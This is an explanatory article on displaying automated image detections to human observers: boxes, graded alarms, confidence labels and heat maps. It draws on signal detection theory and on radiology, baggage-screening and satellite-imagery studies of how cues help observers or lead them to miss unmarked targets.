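# How to display automated detections in images: boxes, likelihood alarms, confidence marks and heat maps

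## What a detection cue shows and how its effects are measured

Radiologists, baggage screeners and satellite imagery analysts search images for targets that are rarely present, and many now work with software that searches the same images. This software, called a detector, gives each part of an image a score for how closely it resembles a target. A person, called the observer, still makes the final judgment. Observers usually see a detection cue instead of the scores themselves. A detection cue is anything the display adds to an image to show where the detector found a target or how likely a target is to be present.

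A detection cue can be a box, a tint, a number or a warning beside the picture. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates detection software used in medicine. Its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers any system meant to mark, highlight or "in any other manner direct attention to portions of an image". It warns that a clinician's performance may depend on the size, shape, number and timing of the marks, and on whether their outline is solid or dashed. Two products with identical detectors could therefore affect their users differently.

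### One satellite image, from pixels to boxes

In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) used restaurants of one fast-food chain as targets, seen from above in greyscale satellite images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, roughly a restaurant with part of its car park, contained at least part of a target. The program moves a window of this size across the image and assigns each result to the pixel at the window's centre. Because a restaurant covers many pixels, a smoothing filter then blends neighbouring scores, producing a map of high and low scores over the photograph.

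To turn the score map into boxes, the program finds the highest score, draws a red square around it, erases the surrounding scores so that boxes cannot overlap, and looks for the next highest score. It stops when no remaining score reaches 0.5. This cut-off is the threshold, the minimum score at which a system shows a mark.

The procedure drew between 2 and 15 boxes on each image, with an average of six. No image held more than one restaurant, so on average at least five boxes per image were wrong. The detector did well on test patches, where it recognised 88.6% of the targets and correctly rejected 99.5% of the rest. But an image of that size contains more than 800,000 overlapping patches, so an error rate of 0.5% would put about 4,000 of them above the threshold. These patches cluster together, leaving a handful of false boxes.

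### The same scores in different displays

Boxes are only one way to show such a landscape. Suppose it has three hills, with scores of 0.95 at place A, 0.55 at place B and 0.45 at place C. The table shows how the main formats display these scores with a threshold of 0.5 and, for the graded warning, a second threshold at 0.8.

| Format | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| Binary mark (box, circle, arrow) | Identical boxes on A and B, nothing on C |
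| Likelihood alarm with three grades | One warning for the whole image, "target likely", because A passes 0.8; a best score between 0.5 and 0.8 would give "target possible", and a lower one "target unlikely" |
| Confidence-coded marker | A box labelled 95 on A and a box labelled 55 on B (or a solid and a dashed outline); C appears only if the designer lowers the threshold |
| Soft highlighting | The photograph itself turns deep red at A and about half as red at B and C, which look nearly alike |
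| Subtractive cueing | A stays sharp while less interesting ground blurs or dims; nothing covers the target |
| Score map | A heat map, beside the image or over it, with a hot peak at A and two lower ones at B and C |

Only one of B and C gets a box, although they differ by just a tenth, while A and B look the same despite differing by four tenths. Formats that show grades avoid this jump, but the observer has to interpret a shade or a number. A label of 95 is useful only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 in 100 of the places with that label are targets.

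A score map shows the probability that each location contains a target. A saliency map looks similar but shows the image regions that most influenced a model's output, and the target may lie outside those regions.

Some satellite products assign every pixel a class, such as forest or housing, and colour the whole scene by class. An uncertainty layer then shows how uncertain the classification is at each pixel.

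### Hits, false alarms and the observer's own cut-off

The terms for measuring a cue's effects come from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that studies yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence. A hit is a report of a target that is present, a miss is a failure to report one, and a false alarm is a report of a target where there is none. The hit rate is the share of targets that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets.

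Neither rate means much alone, since anyone can reach a 100% hit rate by saying "target" every time. The theory assumes that each image or place gives the observer some amount of evidence, that targets give more on average, and that the distributions for targets and non-targets overlap. The observer says "target" whenever the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, the criterion. A low (liberal) criterion yields more hits and more false alarms than a high (conservative) one. The detector has a similar cut-off, its threshold, and a cue can shift the observer's criterion without changing that threshold.

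The sensitivity index, d′, aims to measure ability apart from the criterion. It is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations, and Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An observer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.1, as does a more cautious observer with 53% hits and 2% false alarms. Plotting hit rate against false alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and both observers lie on the same one. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as a number from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation. The restaurant detector had an AUC of 0.992 but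 still produced its six boxes per image.

Two complications affect how far to trust these numbers. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence from targets is as tightly bunched as the evidence from non-targets, and in image inspection it seems not to be, perhaps because some targets are much harder to see than others. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 professional baggage screeners to call bags suspicious more readily, the screeners' d′ fell, although nothing suggested that they had become worse at seeing weapons. A display that merely made observers readier to say "target" could, in the same way, look as though it had damaged their ability. The remedy is a variant that allows for unequal spread:

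d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

In this formula, s is the spread of the non-target evidence divided by the spread of the target evidence. After a second experiment, in which 124 screeners rated their confidence, the researchers recommended calculating d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d′ when a full ROC curve is not available.

The other complication is whether to count errors per image or per location. In a free search of a large image, a false alarm could land anywhere, so each empty image offers many chances for one. Kneusel and Mozer treated an image as 100 separate patches and converted the rates accordingly, assuming that errors in different patches are independent. If observers wrongly pick some spot in 20% of empty images, the rate per patch is about 0.2%. The conversion raises d′. In one of their experiments, people without any cue found 18% of the restaurants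 and still had a d′ of 1.90. Displays within one experiment can still be compared, because the same conversion applies to all of them, but a d′ per patch should not be compared with a d′ per image.

### What rarity does to a mark

Prevalence, the share of images or locations that contain a target, affects how likely a mark is to be right. Suppose five of 1,000 images each contain one target. A system that marks all five targets has a hit rate of 100%. If it averages 0.5 marks per image, it makes 500 marks, of which 5 are right and 495 are wrong. Its positive predictive value, the share of marks that point to a real target, is 1%.

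Now give the same detector a typical laboratory set in which half of the 1,000 images contain a target. It marks all 500 targets and makes about as many false marks as before. One mark in two is now right, though nothing about the detector has changed. Observers who learn to respect marks in the second setting have learned something that does not hold in the first, where a person who dismissed every mark unseen would be right 99 times in 100 and would throw away every target. (How far a single mark should move an observer's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the mark is when a target is present than when it is absent.)

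The proportions are realistic for overhead imagery. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) describes an earlier search, by Marcum and colleagues, of about 90,000 square kilometres along the south-eastern coast of China. A detector reduced the area to some 2,100 candidate locations. The region has 16 known missile sites, so even if the list included all of them, fewer than one candidate in 100 was real. The system was still useful, because reviewing the list took about 42 minutes, a little over a second per candidate, and was 81 times faster than unaided search. A low positive predictive value is tolerable when each check is this quick, but it is a heavier burden when each false mark leads to a biopsy or an hour's study.

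Observers also respond differently when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for the same kind of target at medium and at low prevalence. At low prevalence, observers' criteria became much more conservative, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. In earlier experiments of this kind, the share of missed targets rose from about 10% to 30 or 40%. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size may be smaller than the pooled figure, because small studies reported the largest effects and because the shift was greater in experiments that gave people feedback after every trial, which few workplaces do.

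### Three questions for every format

A display of detections has to raise overall accuracy, let observers reject wrong marks, and leave them able to find unmarked targets, the real targets that the detector missed. Failures on the last two are forms of automation bias, in which observers rely on the presence or absence of a mark instead of examining the image themselves.

Measuring only the overall effect of a cue can hide the harm from wrong or missing marks, because gains on some cases can cancel losses on others. The clearest example is a British trial of prompts for breast screening. Fifty trained readers examined the mammograms of 180 women twice, once with a detector's prompts and once without, and decided whom to recall for further tests. The original analysis found that the prompts had no significant effect on decisions about either the cancers or the healthy cases, and one could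 easily have concluded that readers ignored them.

In *CAD in mammography* (CAD is computer-aided detection), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) re-examined the paper forms on which readers had marked what they saw and where. Leaving out the obvious cancers, they counted 82 features that were signs of malignancy, of which the detector had correctly prompted 48 and missed 34. When prompts were displayed, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call the 48 prompted features suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to call the other 34 suspicious. Averaged over all 82 features, this was a fall of 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the prompts had influenced the readers. False prompts also made readers 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless feature suspicious.

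The forms also showed that in 13.5% of the apparently correct recalls, with or without prompts, the reader had recalled the patient because of the wrong part of the breast. Scoring only whether the reader recalled the right patient counts these as successes. A satellite equivalent would be an analyst who correctly reports that an image contains a missile site but points to a warehouse.

Averaging over people can mislead just as averaging over targets can. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in the same trial data, prompts helped 44 of the readers gain 1.6 points on the 45 easier cancers, while the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult ones. The second figure calls for caution because it comes from only six readers and the analysts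 chose the cut-offs between groups after seeing where the effects lay. The detector correctly prompted only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, but the loss cannot simply be attributed to missing prompts, because it was not significant among the incorrectly prompted cancers alone.

Detectors tend to miss targets that people also find hard. This one correctly prompted 37 of the 45 cancers that were easier than those 15. Observers may therefore find fewer unmarked targets than marked ones because the unmarked ones are harder to see, even if the display has no effect. A fair test compares how often people find the same unmarked targets with and without the display.

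Graded displays also need a rule for which targets count as "unmarked", because soft highlighting puts at least a faint tint on nearly everything. Kneusel and Mozer divided targets by whether the detector's output reached 0.5, the threshold for a box. They used the same division whether people saw boxes, tints or the bare photograph.

### Where the evidence comes from

Radiology supplies so much of the evidence partly because FDA rules require manufacturers of medical image analysers to show that the device improves the performance of the people who read with it. A good score for the software alone is not enough. Medicine also has biopsies, which can confirm afterwards what was in the image. In laboratory psychology, experimenters place every target themselves and decide when the simulated detector will be wrong. This control allowed earlier mammogram-search experiments to separate the benefit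 of correct cues from the harm of incorrect ones. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) takes those findings as its starting point.

Studies of novices and studies of experts both differ from an imagery analyst's work. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* used 200 cancer-free mammograms, with one of four cancers pasted into 12 of them. The observers had no medical training, so the pasted masses had to be plain to anyone who looked straight at them. Such an experiment tests whether people look in the right place, but provides little evidence of whether they can judge an ambiguous shape once they have found it. Studies of experts have skilled observers but a less realistic proportion of targets. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, by Matsumoto, Kikuchi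 and colleagues (2026), only three radiologists took part, and 120 of their 180 chest X-rays contained a nodule or mass. In screening practice, fewer than one case in 100 has a target. Studies use a higher proportion because, as FDA acknowledges, a test of a very rare disease under actual clinical conditions may need too many patients to be practical.

Far fewer studies use overhead imagery, and not all of them test analysts. The observers in the restaurant experiments were online workers, and Kneusel and Mozer left open how much an expert would gain from either boxes or tints. Caruso and colleagues offer some reassurance, since they found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how rarity shifts the criterion. But their professionals were radiologists and security officers, and the finding is about rarity, not directly about reactions to cues. *What is Human in Judgment?*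 (2026) comes closer to the intended users because it compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Its participants identified airplanes with advice from an AI or a human analyst, which is a different task from searching a wide scene that may contain no airplane.

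## How much information a threshold throws away

A box on an image reduces a detector's score to a single fact, that the score passed the threshold. What this costs depends on how far each score ought to move an observer's opinion. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds, the probability that a target is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

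At a prevalence of 1%, the odds of a target before any cue are 1 to 99. A cue that is nine times as probable at targets as elsewhere has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the odds to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

### From a score to a probability

Suppose the scores of non-targets follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of targets follow a curve of the same shape centred on d′. The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the target curve at x divided by the height of the non-target curve:

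LR(x) = exp(−(x − d′)²/2) ÷ exp(−x²/2) = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

A detector with a d′ of 2.56 and a threshold at 1.28, halfway between the mean scores for non-targets and targets, marks 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets. A mark therefore has an average likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. The likelihood ratios of individual marks vary widely around that average, because each extra standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of a target by about 13.

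| What the observer learns about a location | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a target at 1% prevalence | At 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a mark | 9 | 8% | 90% |
| Its score is just over the threshold | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Its score is 3.0 | 82 | 45% | 99% |
| It has no mark | 0.11 | 0.1% | 10% |

Targets and non-targets produce a score just over the threshold equally often, so the score is not evidence either way, and a location with that score has a 1% chance of holding a target. An observer who sees only the box will give that location a probability of 8%, the same as a location that should get 45%. A location just under the threshold also has a 1% chance of holding a target, but an observer who sees no box there will give it 0.1%.

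Among 10,000 locations containing 100 targets, this detector draws 1,080 marks, of which 90 are correct. About 46 marks have scores above 3.0, and 33 of those are targets. About 780 have scores below 2.0, and 19 of those are targets. An observer with time to check 50 marks would find about 33 targets by starting with the highest scores, but about four by choosing marks at random. Likelihood alarms, which show a few grades instead of exact scores, would preserve much of this advantage.

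### The most that two sources can achieve

The observer also looks at the image, and that look has a likelihood ratio of its own. If the two sources are independent, meaning that among targets, and likewise among non-targets, one score gives no clue to the other, their likelihood ratios multiply. Multiplying the ratios amounts to adding the scores, each weighted by its own d′:

combined evidence = d′₁x₁ + d′₂x₂

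For non-targets this sum has a mean of 0, and for targets its mean is d′₁² + d′₂². In both cases its standard deviation is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Dividing the distance between the means by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the pair:

d′ combined = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

An observer with a d′ of 2.0 who had the example detector's exact scores, and weighted them perfectly, would reach 3.25.

With a binary mark, even a perfect observer falls short of this. The best use of a mark is to keep two personal cut-offs, a lenient one for marked places and a strict one for the rest. Within each group, however, the observer must treat a barely marked place like a strongly marked one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible result for many pairings of person and aid, and found that a simple formula fits it closely:

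d′ with a binary aid ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 d′₁d′₂)

A binary mark is most useful when the person and the aid are about equally good. When both have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3 with a binary mark and 1.41 with exact scores. If the person's d′ stays at 1 and the aid's is only 0.5, the pair can reach at most 1.08 with a mark, hardly better than the person alone. If the aid's d′ is 2, the pair can reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

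These are upper limits, and reaching them requires the right threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an automated alarm and the person who responds to it as two noisy, partly correlated channels in one detection system. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best hit and false alarm rates for the machine alone, but in their model that threshold is not the best for the machine and person together. They concluded that choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind could bring large gains.

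The example detector shows the effect even without any workload. Suppose the final decisions may include false alarms on at most 1% of non-targets. Under this limit, the detector alone does best with a threshold of 2.33, where it finds 59% of targets, and the observer alone finds 37%. If the detector keeps that threshold and passes its marks to an ideal observer, together they find 69%. Lowering the threshold to 1.8 raises this to 74%, because the observer can reject most of the extra false marks and benefit from the extra correct ones. Lowering it further, to 1.28, brings the figure back to 69%. If the detector passed on its exact scores instead of marks, they would find 82%.

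An ideal observer never does worse for seeing a mark, because the observer can always ignore it. Real operators have other work to do, though, and false alarms take time. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

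### When detector and observer make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption for two parties who examine the same pixels. A round storage tank may look like a missile launch pad to the software and to the analyst for the same reason, its outline. In the British mammogram trial, too, the detector missed most of the cancers that readers found difficult. If r is the correlation between the two scores, the same for targets and non-targets, the ideal becomes:

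d′ combined = √((d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r d′₁d′₂) / (1 − r²))

With a correlation of 0.5, the example pair drops from 3.25 to 2.69, barely above the detector's own 2.56. The correlation removes most of the benefit of having two judges, and a better display cannot restore it.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who monitored a system for abnormal states while steering a cursor in a tracking task. The alarm used the same information as the person, partly different information, or entirely separate information. The more their information overlapped, the worse the person and alarm performed together, and with high overlap the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. The researchers thought the overlapping conditions were probably closer to real life.

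Observers can also lose accuracy by counting shared evidence twice. Suppose the tank's outline gives an analyst a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a launch pad, and the detector then marks the tank because of the same outline. An analyst who treats the mark as independent evidence multiplies 9 by 9 and gets 81, which at 1% prevalence means a probability of 45%. The correct probability is still 8%, because the mark adds no new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake. In the model, AI advice still helps them when their evidence overlaps little with the AI's. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one is worth consulting. At high overlap, assistance is never the best option, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide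 alone.

Designers could correct for the correlation between a person's errors and the AI's if they knew its size, but they rarely know it for a particular observer. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines decision rules that must help even when the correlation is uncertain. A gain is still possible when the errors are positively correlated, but the person can safely use less of the AI's signal.

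### Scores that are not probabilities

The arithmetic above assumes that the observer knows what each score means. An observer who sees "95%" on a display may read it as the probability of a target, but that reading may be wrong even if the developer calibrated the score carefully. Suppose half the locations in the calibration test set held a target. The prior odds were then even, so a label of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, corresponded to a likelihood ratio of 19. When the same detector searches images at 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the same ratio gives odds of 19 to 99, so a location labelled 95% has a 16% chance of holding a target.

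The restaurant detector's scores were poorly calibrated. With calibrated scores, at least half of its boxes would have been right, but at most about one in six were. Its AUC was high anyway, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change. Poor calibration does less harm when observers use the scores only to decide where to look first than when they weigh the numbers against their own judgment.

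### How people respond to alarms of differing value

People adjust to how often an alarm is right, though seldom in line with Bayes' rule. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated control room. An alarm checked containers of a chemical product, catching 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 40% of the sound ones. The experiments kept these rates fixed and varied how common faults were, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group.

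In one experiment, 56 students had to obey or ignore each alarm without being able to check it, while also doing mental arithmetic. A right decision gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so the best policy was to obey every alarm if most were correct and none if most were false. When 70 or 90% of alarms were correct, nearly everyone obeyed nearly all of them. Among the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 3 obeyed practically all, and 16 obeyed some and ignored others. If 30% of alarms are correct, ignoring them all gives the right decision 70% of the time, while obeying a random 30% of them gives it 58% of the time. Earlier work by Bliss and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues review, had found this mixed response, known as probability matching, in most participants.

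Another 80 students could check each container before deciding, which took about eight seconds and always revealed the truth. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were correct, participants checked most of them and made the right decision in 98% of cases, compared with 82% when 70% were correct. They readily accepted a 10% risk of obeying a false alarm but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, although the penalty was the same for both errors. Checking left less time for the arithmetic. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds had little effect, but adding a third task had more, and when only 10% of alarms were correct, 3 of 12 participants went back to ignoring more than 90% of them.

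An observer with a marked image is closer to the students who could check, since the evidence is there on the screen, but looking at it does not always settle the matter. The results for silent alarms bear on unmarked areas. When 98% of silences were correct, the students who could check left practically all of them unchecked. At 93%, they checked about 40%, but with the third task only about 9%. In the worked example, 99.9% of unmarked places are truly empty, which gives a busy observer even less reason to look at them, although they contain 10 of the 100 targets. (The experiments cannot fully separate trust in the alarm from the effect of rarity, because the researchers changed the alarm's predictive value by changing the number of faults.)

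### Whether observers use the grades

Meyer and Kuchar's review of older experiments found that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the resulting loss in performance by comparing people's results with those of several fixed strategies. Participants, mostly young adults at an Australian university, judged whether a square of random dots was mainly blue or mainly orange, when the true split was 52 to 48. Before each image, a simulated aid with a d′ of 3, correct 93% of the time, displayed its answer. In two of the three experiments it added a confidence rating, as in "Orange 2.14", and participants were told that a higher rating meant the answer was more likely to be correct. The aid's errors were independent of the participants', which is the most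 favourable case for combining the two.

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, leaving it 1.00 below the ideal combination and 0.69 below the best possible use of a binary cue. People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always copied the aid's answer, and roughly 96 or 97% with ideal combination. They shifted their cut-offs toward the aid's advice, but only about half as far as they should have.

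The ratings brought no measurable benefit. People who saw only the colour gained 0.55. Those who saw the ratings gained 0.48 in one experiment and 0.58 in another, where they also earned points for correct answers. Under ideal use, the ratings would have been worth about 0.3 more than the plain answer. The comparison between the two experiments without points was just precise enough to exclude a benefit of that size, but not a smaller one. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley later varied how the aid displayed its cues and found no effect on how much people depended on it.

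Lack of skill with numbers does not explain this well. Giving equal weight to one's own impression and the aid's rating would have come within 0.1 of the ideal. Even a crude rule, such as accepting the aid's answer when its rating is high and overruling it when the rating is low, would have made some use of the information. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants were avoiding the effort of reading and remembering a number on each trial. Participants also had no information about how the ratings were distributed, so at first they couldn't know whether 2.14 was high. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people working together come much closer to the ideal than people working with an aid.

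The shortfall is largest when an aid could help most. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a similar task with aids of differing reliability, and they fell furthest below the best possible result when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The shortfall also occurs in tasks that don't involve coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people deciding whether two faces matched also performed close to the least efficient strategies, and it notes the same pattern in earlier studies of visual search and target detection.

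The formulas therefore give an upper limit on how much a graded cue can add to an observer's judgment, but they cannot predict whether observers will use the grades. They also leave out the possible benefit of helping observers decide where to look. Participants in the dot experiments never had to make that decision; they had a single image to judge, with the two answers equally common. In a wide image with a thousand marks, observers could gain by looking at the strongest marks first, even if they gave no thought to likelihood ratios.

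## Boxes, arrows and other all-or-nothing marks

A box on an image shows where a detector's score passed the threshold. It also draws the observer's eyes to that place, leaves less time for the rest of the image, and makes whatever is inside look more like a target. Where there is no box, the observer may conclude that there is nothing to find. These effects occur whether or not the detector is right.

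### How a box changes the search

A bright outline on a grey picture stands out even at the edge of vision, so the eyes can jump to it. In the chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, three radiologists looked at a correctly boxed nodule or mass 1.3 seconds sooner, on average, than without the box, and kept their eyes on it 1.3 seconds longer. All three found more of these lesions when they were boxed. Their detection rates rose from 70 to 83%, from 82 to 99% and from 64 to 85%.

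An early look is valuable because people often miss rare targets by ending their search before looking at them. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite eye-movement research in which this caused most misses of rare targets.

It is less clear whether boxes also narrow the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers and colleagues (2025), radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI system. With the AI, they were more accurate, looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast overall. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with their own experiment, in which the three radiologists covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image when they had boxes. Part of that difference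 may come from the order of the sessions, since the radiologists saw the boxed images first and could have gone faster the second time. The gaze results also cover only images with correctly placed boxes. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that marks on CT scans of the colon likewise drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

A narrower search is harmless if the reader skips only empty tissue. Marks are more dangerous when observers rely on them to judge what the tissue is. In one experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 24 people learned to recognise eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, and then searched mammograms for them. Some images without a mass had a red box at a random position in the breast, so the tissue inside was no more suspicious than the tissue outside. When masses were rare, people reported a mass in 47% of the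 mass-free images with a box and 32% of those without a box.

A misplaced box also affected how people judged the masses they did find. They correctly judged a cancer to be cancerous 74% of the time when the image had no box and 72% when the box was on the cancer, but only 60% when the box was elsewhere. They may have taken a box elsewhere as evidence that the mass was harmless.

### When every candidate has a box

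In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019) came close to testing the effect of a suggested verdict by itself. In the study, 120 observers searched rendered outdoor scenes for people carrying weapons. Each scene contained 20 small figures, up to three of them armed. The detector put red boxes around people it classed as armed and blue boxes around people it classed as unarmed. It could be wrong about whether someone had a weapon, but it never put a box on empty ground.

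Four groups of 30 observers each did two 20-minute sessions, with one group for each order of working with and without the boxes. With boxes, observers made fewer false alarms, and their eyes typically reached a target by the third place they looked. The boxes did not reliably change the share of targets that observers missed without looking at them.

The researchers divided observers by whether their hit rate in the first session was above or below the detector's. The sensitivity index, d′, was 2.84 without boxes and 3.13 with them for the better observers, and 2.42 and 2.62 for the weaker ones. The detector alone had a d′ of 2.78. (These averages pool both sessions. A stricter comparison of groups in the second session found no reliable change in d′, so the gains are uncertain.)

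The weaker observers would therefore have done better by copying the detector's answers, as would the people who judged coloured dots in Bartlett and McCarley's study. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula for binary aids, the weaker observers could have reached a d′ of about 3.4 if their errors had been independent of the detector's. They also spent less time on each image when they had the boxes. The better observers contributed information that the detector lacked, and with boxes they did better than the detector alone and better than they did without boxes.

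### Outlines, padding and arrows

FDA warns that the size, shape and outline of a mark may affect clinicians, and the warning applies to any image in which targets are small. A detector's box usually fits tightly around the object, so its lines run close to the object's edges. People recognise a shape less easily when other contours lie near it. This effect, called crowding, is strongest away from the centre of gaze. A tight box can therefore draw the eye to a faint target but also make the target harder to identify.

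Wildlife researchers have this problem with photographs from automatic cameras. A program called MegaDetector boxes anything that may be an animal, and a person sometimes has to confirm the detection or name the species. One remedy is to leave a gap, called padding, between the object and the outline. In tests with such photographs, it improved people's performance when the animals were hard to see. A coloured outline and a blur over everything outside the box both directed attention effectively.

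Padding makes a box cover much more of the image. A box that fits a vehicle 40 pixels across encloses 1,600 pixels, and ten pixels of padding on every side raise this to 3,600. In a crowded car park the larger box would include parts of the neighbouring cars, and the observer would have to work out which car the box was marking. The boxes in the mammogram experiments were even larger, at about 9 by 8.5 degrees of the viewer's visual field on images of roughly 11 by 19 degrees, so each covered nearly 40% of the image. Observers still had to search inside the boxes, and in one experiment they missed 5.6% of the rare cancers that the boxes contained.

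An arrow leaves most of the target's outline visible and adds little clutter, so it suits small objects. But it shows only a position, and if two buildings stand near its tip, the observer cannot tell whether it marks one or both. A box shows how far the suspected object extends. The mammogram, chest X-ray and weapon-search experiments all used boxes, so they do not show whether an arrow would do better or worse. Kneusel and Mozer's soft highlighting uses no outlines.

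### The cost to targets without a mark

Researchers worried about unmarked targets long before current AI. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel described the problem in chest X-rays in 1993. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) found that cues in a military task helped people find expected targets in a landscape, but drew attention away from a more important, unexpected target.

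In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two groups of readers, one with a detector's prompts and one without. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, report that the group with prompts recognised 21% of the cancers the detector had missed, while the group without prompts recognised 46%. The groups were made up of different people, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap.

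In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) had 47 observers, who were not radiologists, search for a letter in visual noise in the laboratory. A simulated detector marked 75% of targets and 10% of distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, they raised overall sensitivity, but observers missed more of the unmarked targets than people who worked without marks. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help observers identify items rather than find them. These marks had no measurable benefit, but they also didn't reliably increase misses of unmarked targets. In both experiments, people with marks examined less of the image.

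Kunar and colleagues then tested what happens when targets are rare. They pasted one kind of cancer into normal mammograms. Observers had learned this cancer beforehand and could easily recognise it if they looked straight at it. In one experiment, 24 people searched without boxes. In the next, another 24 saw a red box on some images. They knew that the box would probably contain the cancer if there was one, but that it could also be wrong or missing. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box elsewhere and 20% had no box. The table gives the share of cancers that people missed.

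| Where the box was | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Elsewhere in the breast | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| No boxes in the experiment | 0.7% | 10.2% |

When cancers were frequent, the boxes made little difference in absolute terms. When they were rare, the group with boxes missed a quarter of the cancers in images where no box appeared, two and a half times the share missed by people who never had boxes. The group with boxes missed fewer cancers inside correct boxes, but not by enough to make up for the extra misses elsewhere. Averaged over all cancers in the proportions shown, it missed 11.5%, slightly more than the 10.2% missed by the group without boxes.

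In the rare condition, 3,750 of the 5,000 images had no box, and only 20 of those contained a cancer, so the observers had some reason to relax when no box appeared. They took 0.67 seconds on average to dismiss a cancer-free image without a box, and 0.75 seconds if it had one. A misplaced box did less harm than a missing one, perhaps because any box prompted people to look more carefully, and a careful look was enough to recognise this cancer.

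In the rare condition, people with boxes examined 5,000 images over five sessions, while people without boxes examined only 1,000. Boredom may therefore have contributed to the difference between the two groups, although it cannot easily explain why the same people missed so many more cancers without a box than cancers with one.

The pattern was less consistent for the eight different masses. When masses were rare, people who worked without boxes missed 20% of the cancers. People with boxes missed 3% when the box was on the cancer, 24% when it was elsewhere and 16% when there was no box. The group with boxes therefore missed no more cancers in images without a box than the unaided group did overall. But it also reported a mass in 32% of the empty images without a box, compared with 13% of all empty images for the unaided group. People with boxes may have been more willing to report a mass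 in any image, which would hide a loss in their ability to find one.

In another experiment with frequent masses, people missed 15% of cancers in images without a box and 18% when the box was elsewhere in the image, compared with 8.5% in an unaided group. Comparisons between groups of 24 are rough, but false alarms stayed nearer the unaided level in this experiment, so a greater readiness to say "mass" cannot have hidden the boxes' effect on misses.

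### Experienced readers and current AI

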